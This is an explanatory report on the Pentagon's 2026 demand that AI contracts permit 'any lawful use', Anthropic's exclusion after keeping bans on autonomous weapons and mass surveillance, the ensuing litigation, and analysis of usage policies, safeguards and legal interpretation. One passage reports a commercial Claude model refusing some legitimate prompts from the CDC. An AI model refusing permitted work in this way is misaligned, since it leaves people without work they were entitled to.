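# The Pentagon's demand that AI vendors permit all lawful military uses

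## The demand and the dispute over it

The US Department of Defense buys its most capable artificial intelligence from commercial companies, and those companies attach conditions to what they sell. In January 2026 the head of the Department, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, ordered an end to such conditions. Every Department contract for AI services must permit "any lawful use", so that a vendor's own policy cannot forbid what the law allows. (The Department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, hence his title.)

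Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, accepted most of the Pentagon's demand but kept two prohibitions, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Hegseth cut it off as a supplier. The dispute raises the broader question of whether the government alone decides what a military does with an AI model, or whether the company that built the model may refuse uses it judges dangerous or unreliable.

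### What a usage policy is

A usage policy is a vendor's written rules on what customers may do with its model. Each prohibition in it is a usage restriction. A customer who ignores a restriction breaks the agreement, but the restriction itself does not block the use. A technical safeguard is a limit built into the model or the system around it, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests or a filter that blocks them.

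Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described three limits on the commercial version of Claude in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her August ruling in Anthropic's suit against the Department. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to its usage policy.

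Claude Gov, the version for US national security customers, has much less of the second layer. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" for the Department. Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Department uses the model.

The demand in the court record is for a contract change that would release Anthropic's customer from promises Anthropic could not police anyway. Press accounts tend to blur this. In October 2026 the BBC reported, in a story MyJoyOnline carried as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, that the Pentagon had pressed Anthropic to remove Claude's "safety guardrails", which sounds like a request to re-engineer the model.

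### How Claude came into military use

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the BBC describes Anthropic as the first advanced AI company to have its tools used by agencies doing classified work. The Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025 through other contractors' platforms. The most important was the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence and other data, operated by the software company Palantir. According to MyJoyOnline, people familiar with the system considered Claude a critical tool for sorting through very large quantities of information.

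The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Department, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Department and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, authorized Claude for the most sensitive categories of unclassified data. The two restrictions were in force throughout, and the district court found that the Department did not then regard them as a sign of any security risk.

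In the summer of 2025, the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads its adoption of AI, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four companies: OpenAI in June, and Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. The $200 million is a ceiling, so actual spending may have been lower. Anthropic's two-year agreement was meant to integrate AI capabilities across the Department. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on contract records that The Intercept went to court to obtain, and describes an "intimate" relationship between the military and all four firms, including Anthropic.

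The terms it offered the Department bear this out. By January 2026 the usage policy for Department work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, certain kinds of intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations, meaning attacks on other people's computer systems. Two prohibitions had stood from the start:

- **Lethal autonomous warfare.** Most reporting describes this as a ban on use in fully autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.
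- **Mass surveillance of Americans.** This concerns people in the United States. Foreign intelligence work was already allowed.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth issued three memoranda on 9 January and gave a speech about them three days later. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert for defense contractors, treats the memoranda as a single program for bringing AI into the military at wartime speed. The "any lawful use" instruction is in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) sent to its senior leaders and commanders.

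Most of that strategy is about speed. Hegseth set up seven showcase projects. Agent Network is meant to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). GenAI.mil is meant to give the Department's three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models at every level of classification. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. He also told the Department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as people intend).

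Because the Department must have each new model within a month, it depends heavily on the few companies that can build one. Any conditions they set therefore matter much more than they would in an ordinary software license.

Hegseth addressed vendors' conditions near the end of the memorandum, under a heading about clarifying "Responsible AI" that includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He first rejected models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and asked for benchmarks of "model objectivity" within 90 days. He then required "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and directed that standard "any lawful use" language be added to all the Department's contracts for AI services within 180 days. Counting from the memorandum's date, that deadline was 8 July 2026.

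The memorandum assigns this task to the Under Secretary of War for Acquisition and Sustainment, the official in charge of buying, but Defense One (2026) named the under secretary for research and engineering. The confusion is understandable, since Hegseth gave the research and engineering under secretary, Emil Michael, several other jobs in the same document, and Michael later led the talks with Anthropic.

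In his speech, as reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth defined responsible AI at the Department by its fitness for warfighting rather than the advancement of social or political ideology. His paragraph headed "Responsible AI" does not address the subjects the term usually covers, such as testing, accountability and human oversight. According to Defense One, a use of AI would in practice have to meet only the legal standard that the Department applies to force in general. Hegseth also ordered the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum, so he was loosening the Department's internal rules while removing the vendors' rules.

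### The negotiation

The Department had put the demand to Anthropic months before Hegseth made it general. In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil. According to facts the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, the Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a new provision letting the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but would not drop the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

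From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued by email and traded draft contract language. Amodei defended the restriction on surveillance by writing that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On autonomous warfare, the company held that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that mistakes could have grave consequences. In an email of 15 January, Amodei presented the limits as coming from Anthropic's knowledge of how its own models fail, "not second-guessing" the Department's expertise in running operations. He offered more than once to help the Department move off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong vendor.

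Anthropic also held that giving up the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values" and erode its founding purpose. A better model can resolve an objection about reliability but may not resolve one about values, and the Department had some reason to wonder which kind of objection it was facing.

The talks went badly early on. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December Michael put to Amodei a hypothetical case in which hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help to stop them, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. Michael later gave the court a sworn account of a meeting on 4 December, which was quite possibly the same conversation. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception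 to one of the company's red lines. He concluded that Anthropic wanted a role in approving military operations. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

Both sides also argued their positions in public. Hegseth was quoted as saying that the Department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In January, Amodei published a long essay that called for hard limits on AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons within democracies, and on 12 February he gave the New York Times an interview on the same subject. Michael and Amodei both mentioned the "noise" around the talks in their emails to each other.

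On 24 February Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the Department had other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" or face either exclusion as a security risk or legal compulsion to supply the model without restrictions.

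Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. He accepted that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. But he argued that in a narrow set of cases AI can undermine democratic values, and that some uses are beyond what current technology can do safely and reliably.

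At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those, like the Department, that already relied on it. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that the Department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused the company of trying to seize a veto over the military's operational decisions (how, when and against whom to use force or intelligence). He directed his staff to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems and its contractors' work. He also told every company that does business with the military to stop doing business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

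The emails nevertheless continued for a few more days. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei that he had gone over the latest draft with the Department's lawyers, adding, "I think we are very close here". Hegseth had signed the formal designation the day before, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. The district court found the email hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum of 2 March, which had called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat. The email at least suggests that the two sides were closer on the contract than their public statements implied.

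### Where things stood in December 2026

Removing Claude took longer than six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the break, and the military kept using Claude during the war. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Department was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by the following month. In early October, the Department told reporters that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", a statement that also appears in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Several people familiar with the matter had told the BBC that Claude was still in use the week before, in intelligence work and in operations against Iran.

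The Pentagon may not have stopped using Claude entirely. Asked on CNBC on 20 November whether it was using Claude at all, Michael said "Not for sort of war activities", nor for the supply chain, nor for "those things that they refuse to do". His answer is narrower than the October statement. The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which is a repost and so a weak source, but the words are Michael's. In the same interview he complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. This does not fit the court's finding that Anthropic had offered to drop everything except the two restrictions. He may have had the company's older or commercial terms in mind.

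MyJoyOnline reports that Anthropic's rivals Google, xAI and OpenAI signed contracts with the Pentagon during the legal fight, and that some military departments have used OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 8 July that its Department contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Anthropic lost its place over the same two subjects. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Department accepts some language on both, and its disagreement with Anthropic was over how binding that language should be and who interprets it, though OpenAI's summary of its own contracts cannot settle that.

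The administration's policy has changed slightly on secondary points. In June 2026, Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to give the Department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The Department still excludes Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the exclusion in early September despite remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Michael repeated in November that Anthropic is "definitely" a supply-chain risk.

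The litigation is unfinished. The government had designated Anthropic under two statutes. Lin struck down one designation on 27 August, but the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. The second ruling lets the Department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

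By 4 December neither a decision on the rehearing nor a settlement had become public. Anthropic's relations with the rest of the administration are better. White House officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies on 3 December to set dates for safety controls and outside audits under a voluntary accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

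## What the clause changes in a contract

A vendor's usage policy binds the Department only if a contract incorporates it. The Department buys AI by several routes, and the route determines who agreed to follow the policy, which document takes precedence if two conflict, and what a vendor can do about a breach.

### How a vendor's terms reach the Department

The government ordinarily buys through contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), its main rulebook for purchasing. For commercial software, the FAR's traditional rule is that an agency accepts the license the vendor offers the public, as long as that license is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. If the license includes a usage policy, the policy applies to the agency too. An agency that needs a use the policy forbids can negotiate different terms or buy something else.

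The standard terms for commercial purchases also rank the parts of a contract in case they conflict. Traditionally, a software license ranks below the clauses that carry out statutes and executive orders. The "any lawful use" clause rests on a memorandum from Hegseth, so it would probably not outrank a license automatically, and its drafters would be wise to write the priority into the clause itself. (The administration is also rewriting the FAR, so these defaults may shift.)

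Under a FAR contract the government has powers that no ordinary customer has, such as ending the contract for its own convenience. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) explains that a contractor who thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep performing and bring a claim afterwards under the Contract Disputes Act, normally for money. That works well enough for a vendor the government has underpaid, but a vendor whose model the government used for a purpose the contract forbids may have no financial loss to claim.

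Anthropic's $200 million agreement of July 2025 was an other transaction agreement, a form Congress lets the Department use for prototypes outside the FAR. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to these agreements, and the parties write their own terms on disputes, termination and precedence, or leave them out. Tillipman, who specializes in procurement law at George Washington University, notes that much of the reporting suggests the newer AI deals take this form too. OpenAI has not said which form its deal takes.

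Claude first reached the Department through platform partners such as Palantir. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, these partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for Department work. If a military analyst ignored a restriction, Anthropic's natural complaint would be against Palantir, and Palantir's position would depend on its own contract with the Department. The developer can therefore have carefully written terms and still have little say over how the Department uses its model.

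### What the clause displaces, and whom it reaches

Under a usage policy, a military use must be lawful and must not be prohibited by the vendor. An "any lawful use" clause removes the second requirement, so the vendor no longer has a contractual ground for objecting to a use that the law permits. The clause does not make any unlawful use lawful, and by itself it does not change price, liability or what the vendor may do with the Department's data.

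The vendor also loses bargaining power. Tillipman points out that once "any lawful use" is the starting point, a vendor has to justify and negotiate each piece of oversight it wants. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi called the demand "highly unusual language", though that is one commentator's impression of contracting practice.

The version of the clause that the Department presented to Anthropic covered the Department's contractors and subcontractors as well as its own staff. In practice the Department needs this coverage because companies do so much of its computing work. Without it, the usage policy could still restrict a contractor's employee but not the officer working alongside them.

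Hegseth's memorandum covers every contract through which the Department buys AI services, wording broad enough to include a contract for a platform that runs another company's model. But a platform company can pass on only the rights that the developer gave it. If Palantir promised the Department any lawful use of Maven while Anthropic's policy still bound Palantir, Palantir could not honor both commitments. It would have to persuade Anthropic to drop the restrictions or replace Claude with another model, so the clause puts pressure on the developer even if the developer has no contract with the Department.

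### The missing standard text and the civilian drafts

No standard "any lawful use" clause had become public by early December 2026, five months after Hegseth's July deadline. A LexBlog legal note on the January memorandum said the language had not yet been publicly released. In March, Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic* cited a Financial Times report in which a source said the Department was considering such conditions for future military contracts. The Department may have issued a clause without publishing it or negotiated the language deal by deal, which is easy to do in other transaction agreements.

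The Department did publish standard AI contract language in October, but it covers the administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported on the memorandum of 20 October from John Tenaglia, the Department's principal director for contracting policy. It gives buyers templates for enforcing these principles and lets them adapt the wording to each purchase.

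According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, vendors may have to provide their acceptable use policies and, depending on the risk, details of their safeguards and content moderation. They also have 15 business days to answer a written notice about outputs that seem to break the principles. The Department's buyers therefore still expect vendors to have usage policies, but those policies may not bind the Department, since a vendor can keep a policy for the public and waive it for one customer.

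In March, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a much more detailed clause for civilian agencies' AI purchases. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contracting officers to insert it in contracts for AI capabilities. The draft clause gave the government a license to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", which Mint reported would be irrevocable.

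According to a law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), the clause would also override every other contract term about AI, including commercial license terms the government had already accepted. It would prohibit contractors from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of their own discretionary policies. Contractors would not have to repeat the clause in their subcontracts (it was not a mandatory "flow-down"), but they would be responsible for the compliance of the commercial AI companies they relied on.

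GSA's draft of 17 June then pulled back from the lawful-purpose license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause appeared on 28 September and took effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) attributes the revision of the March draft to substantial industry criticism of its breadth, including the license and a ban on foreign AI components.

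Neither that account nor FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes a lawful-purpose license in the final version, though a summary can omit things. In March, GSA had wanted to stop vendors' policies from limiting outputs. By September, FedScoop reports, it was requiring contractors to tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails.

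GSA's final clause also requires contractors to pass some duties to subcontractors that handle government data. As Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains, a contractor remains responsible even when it does not control the underlying model.

### Training, live safeguards and the usage policy

The three limits on commercial Claude work in quite different ways.

Training changes the model itself, so a trained refusal remains when the model is deployed on a classified network that its developer cannot reach, and amending the contract does not remove it. Anthropic uses training because a language model can produce responses that diverge from its developers' goals, a risk that grows when the model acts with little human supervision.

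Live safeguards run alongside the model and check users' requests or the model's outputs. They can stop a harmful request only if they are set up to block it, and the vendor learns of the request only if the system reports it. Blocking and reporting both depend on where the model runs and who operates the equipment.

The usage policy works only if the customer keeps its promises, or if the vendor discovers a breach and has some way to respond.

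In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, had a legitimate purpose but still ran into a technical limit when the general commercial Claude model it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The court contrasted that model with the specially tailored Claude Gov.

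On Claude Gov, the two restrictions were only promises, which Anthropic could neither enforce technically nor check. Once a Claude model was on the Department's systems, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down. It also could not patch the model as a software company would, because any update required training a new model. The Department and outside cloud providers would then test the replacement before approving it for use.

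Anthropic relied on other people for what it learned about the Department's use of Claude. Michael complained in the litigation that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The executive had made the remark to a software vendor that supports the Department's operations. Amodei told the Department before the break that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Biddle reported that Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war.

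The contract records that Biddle describes slightly qualify this picture. Under all four agreements of July 2025, the companies could receive test data, plans for AI adoption and "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions". In return they would brief the Department on their models, take part in simulated scenarios and forecast their products' risks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the dangers of their own products. The Department's briefings were also not a record of what users had asked Claude to do.

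The Department fought hard to remove promises that it could have broken unobserved, probably in part because institutions with lawyers do not like to plan on breaching contracts, and neither do their suppliers. Palantir had agreed to the policy and could lose access to Claude over a violation. Although Anthropic could not reach the old model, it could also decline to provide new ones, which Hegseth was in a hurry to get.

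### Whether a vendor must remove trained refusals

Hegseth told the Department to use "models free from usage policy constraints". Read narrowly, the phrase covers the vendor's written rules. Tillipman thinks it could also reasonably cover technical guardrails and refusals. On that broader reading, the Department would not want to rely on a model that refuses a lawful military request because of its vendor's safety policy.

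She is probably right about what Hegseth wants, but it does not follow that a vendor who signs an "any lawful use" clause must retrain its model. The clause permits the Department to use a system for any lawful purpose. It does not guarantee that the system will carry out every lawful request, just as it does not guarantee that every answer will be correct. A contract needs separate language to require a vendor to remove refusals. GSA wrote such language in March, which it probably would not have done if the lawful-purpose license already imposed that duty.

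A similar term seems to have been considered for the military, since two of the documents that Biddle describes indicate that the Department asked OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals. The Department and OpenAI both said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such provision. If they are right, OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" without accepting a duty to remove refusals. This fits OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which says that the company keeps full discretion over its "safety stack" (its technical safeguards) and will not supply "guardrails off" models.

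Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked a use that the lawful-purposes sentence allows. The wording OpenAI has published does not settle the question.

The Department may not need a clause requiring vendors to train away refusals. It can move the work to a vendor whose model refuses less, which can put heavy commercial pressure on the others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed well aware of this when he spoke to his staff in early March. In remarks that Tillipman quotes, he said he hoped good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer to do whatever the Department wanted.

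Tillipman suggests that the government preferred OpenAI's structure because it removed the danger of a vendor disabling the system during an operation. That is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that Anthropic had no means of disabling Claude Gov. OpenAI, by contrast, says that it runs its model in the cloud, can update the classifiers (programs that screen requests and outputs) and can independently check whether anyone has crossed its red lines. If both descriptions are accurate, the vendor the Department signed with had more technical control than the one it cut off. At least in February, OpenAI did give up the authority to write its own prohibitions on lawful uses.

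### Three ways to write the limit

**A flat prohibition** names a use and bans it. Anthropic's two restrictions were flat prohibitions, and they applied even to uses the law might allow. To object to a use, Anthropic would only have to show that the ban covered it. But someone must settle borderline cases and grant exceptions, and under a vendor's own policy, the vendor does so. Michael objected to this role when he complained about having to call Anthropic in real time.

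An "all lawful purposes" clause by itself lists no prohibited uses. A vendor that objects to a use has to argue with the Department's lawyers that it is illegal.

The contract language OpenAI published on 28 February permits "all lawful purposes", then adds limits on particular subjects, each tied to existing rules. The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or take over other high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval under the same authorities. The text rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and lists the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws. On domestic law enforcement, it defers to the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and to other applicable law.

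These limits are narrower than the red lines on the same web page. One red line is "no use" of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, but the contract prohibits that use only where an existing rule requires human control. OpenAI argues that the agreement still rules out fully autonomous weapons because it covers only cloud deployment, and such a weapon would need the model on the device itself.

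A recital still makes a violation of the law a breach of contract as well, which gives the vendor a reason to terminate. It might also protect the vendor from later changes in the law. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so that the Department could not widen the permitted uses by loosening its own rules.

The published wording supports this only in part. It specifies the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but doesn't specify a version of "Department policy" or of the surveillance statutes. The full contract may contain a general clause fixing which versions apply. This has some practical importance because Trump ordered an update of the directive in June.

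OpenAI added language to the contract on 2 March, after a backlash that included a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Under the new language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The contract also records the Department's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through purchased personal data. The addition brought the contract much closer to a flat prohibition, because it rules out a named practice whether or not another authority forbids it.

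The prohibition is still qualified in two ways. It opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman takes as a sign that the Department will interpret it. It also covers only intentional surveillance, a limit she worries could "swallow the prohibition" if the model produces information about particular Americans as a by-product of a broader task. The explicit mention of purchased data weakens her objection when a request targets Americans, but does little to answer it when the information is a by-product.

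OpenAI also reported a promise that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. The promise appears in the company's explanation but not in the two sentences of contract language it quoted. The Intercept's (2026) criticism of the company's "muddled messaging" that week was partly fair.

### The agreements of May 2026 and the redacted pages

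In May the Department announced agreements to put AI from a larger group of companies on its classified networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DW counted seven, without Oracle. The Department said the tools were for "lawful operational use".

That phrase does not show which kind of wording each company signed. The Decoder guessed that the others had accepted OpenAI's terms. According to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*, one of the companies said its agreement went beyond bare permission and required human oversight in certain situations. The companies also differ in how much control they keep over their models. A customer can normally run and retrain Reflection's open models on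 its own equipment, so their trained refusals offer much less protection against a determined customer than those of a model OpenAI runs in its own cloud.

The contract records include a 27 February amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated the day of the break with Anthropic. Its "System Oversight" section might explain how the safety stack relates to the lawful-purposes sentence, but the government redacted the whole section. Biddle found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI. Those companies may still have oversight terms, because The Intercept was waiting for the government to produce their agreements for classified networks.

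The same amendment lets OpenAI send engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. OpenAI presents its cleared staff as an extra safeguard. Under the released language, they help government employees install and use the system. Any supervisory role would have to appear elsewhere in the contract.

### One request under the three wordings

In a hypothetical case, an analyst in a Department office has phone location records bought from a data broker and asks a model to rank 50,000 people in the United States by how strongly each deserves investigation. The Department's lawyers consider both the purchase and the ranking lawful.

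Under Anthropic's flat prohibition, the company can object that the ranking is mass surveillance of Americans without showing that it is illegal. It would have a good case if the ranking covered 50,000 people and a poor one if it covered 20, since the ban concerns *mass* surveillance. But Anthropic would first have to find out about the ranking. If Claude came through Palantir, Anthropic could then complain to Palantir and withhold future models, but it could not switch off the model already installed. Even withdrawal might fail. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

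If the contract says only "all lawful purposes," the vendor has no contractual objection on these facts. It could argue that the Department's lawyers are wrong, but under a FAR contract it would generally have to keep performing during the dispute. People on the list might have constitutional or statutory claims, but most would never learn that they were on it. Inspectors general and Congress could investigate, but neither they nor the people on the list would be enforcing the vendor's contract. The vendor could decline to renew at the end of the term.

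OpenAI's wording of 28 February would help the company only slightly. The Pentagon could argue that data anyone can buy is not "private information", and that a ranking made for a defined purpose is not "unconstrained monitoring". It could also argue that a human still decides whom to investigate, so the model has not taken over the decision.

The wording of 2 March changes the result because it expressly covers using purchased personal data to monitor Americans. OpenAI could object that the Department had broken the contract even if the ranking was otherwise lawful. The Department might answer that a single ranking is not "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", or that "consistent with applicable laws" permits whatever the law permits. The Department could not easily call the surveillance unintentional, because it had asked for a list of people in the United States.

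The remedy OpenAI names for a breach is terminating the contract, which would happen after the analyst had the ranked list. OpenAI's classifiers could block the request before then, if they recognized it and OpenAI had set them to block it. The Department would then have to argue that its right to "all lawful purposes" obliged OpenAI to turn the classifier off.

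## What "lawful" means and who decides it

An "any lawful use" clause refers to rules outside the contract, so what it allows depends on which rules count as law, who can change them, and whose interpretation prevails when people disagree.

### Six sources of limits

The Department needs legal authority for everything it does, but general authority to fight a war or gather intelligence usually covers the tools it uses. If no rule forbids using an AI model for a task, the Department's lawyers will normally treat that use as lawful. The rules that might forbid it come from six sources.

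| Source | Who can change it | How fast | Who can enforce it | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress and the states by amendment; the Supreme Court by interpretation | Years or decades | Courts, if an injured person sues | Yes |
| Statute | Congress and the President, or Congress alone over a veto | Usually months or years | Courts, prosecutors, and Congress through funding and oversight | Yes, apart from some classified annexes |
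| Treaty | The President and two-thirds of the Senate can join one; presidents have withdrawn alone | Years to join, often six to twelve months to leave | Mainly other governments; US courts if the treaty has domestic effect | Yes |
| Executive order | The President | A day | The President; courts only occasionally | Usually, though some presidential directives stay secret |
| Department directive | The Secretary or deputy secretary | Days to months | The Department and its inspector general | Often |
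| Contract | The parties | Days | The parties | Rarely in full |

The executive branch writes executive orders and directives on its own. If a limit on autonomous weapons appears only in a directive, the Department can expand what it may do under an "any lawful use" clause by rewriting the directive, without breaching the clause. Trump's June memorandum ordered a one-time update of Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that the memorandum also orders the Department to review the directive every year to keep up with AI's capabilities.

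### Whether breaking a directive is "unlawful"

If the contract permits "any lawful use" without further limits, a use that breaks an internal directive is probably still lawful. Courts sometimes hold agencies to their own regulations, especially those that protect individuals, but they are much less willing to enforce internal guidance. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), tax agents had recorded a man's conversations without the approval their agency's manual required. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the recordings, because neither the Constitution nor any statute required that approval.

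A vendor could counter that an officer who ignores a directive may have committed an offense, because military law punishes service members who violate lawful general orders and regulations. This argument is stronger for a directive that gives individuals clear commands than for one that mostly assigns responsibilities and sets up reviews.

The Department can also field an autonomous weapon without the usual senior review and still comply with Directive 3000.09, because the deputy secretary can waive the review for an "urgent military need".

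OpenAI's published contract language mentions Department policy separately from law and regulation, which suggests that its drafters did not expect "lawful" to cover policy. A vendor that wants a directive to bind the Department would be wise to name it in the contract.

### Who interprets the standard

The Department's own lawyers answer most questions about what is lawful. Judge advocates, the military's uniformed lawyers, advise commanders on strikes and other operations. The Department's general counsel handles larger policy questions.

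The most important questions, or those on which agencies disagree, may go to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice on the Attorney General's behalf. Agencies treat its opinions as binding, and it publishes only some of them. In February 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14215, which makes his and the Attorney General's interpretations of law binding on all executive branch employees. A Pentagon lawyer who thinks a use is illegal can say so, but must defer if the Attorney General disagrees.

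Opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel can change what the government considers lawful while the statute stays the same. In August 2002, the office secretly interpreted the federal ban on torture to cover physical pain only when it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. The public learned of the opinion through a leak in June 2004, and the office withdrew it that month. In 2003, a contract allowing "any lawful use" would have permitted more under the government's interpretation than anyone outside the government knew.

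The government's internal lawyers sometimes refuse to approve a program. In 2004, Jack Goldsmith, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that part of a secret surveillance program had no adequate legal basis. President George W. Bush changed the program after senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign. By then it had run for more than two years, and no supplier could have taken part in the legal debate.

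Tillipman calls the government the "first and often only interpreter in the moment" under an "any lawful use" standard. A vendor and the Department may agree today about what the Fourth Amendment requires, but she notes that their agreement lasts only until the government changes its interpretation.

Courts could correct that interpretation, but they rarely get the chance. A plaintiff must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. Surveillance is usually secret, so most of the people it affects will have the same problem. Even a plaintiff who establishes standing may be denied the necessary evidence, since the government can withhold state secrets.

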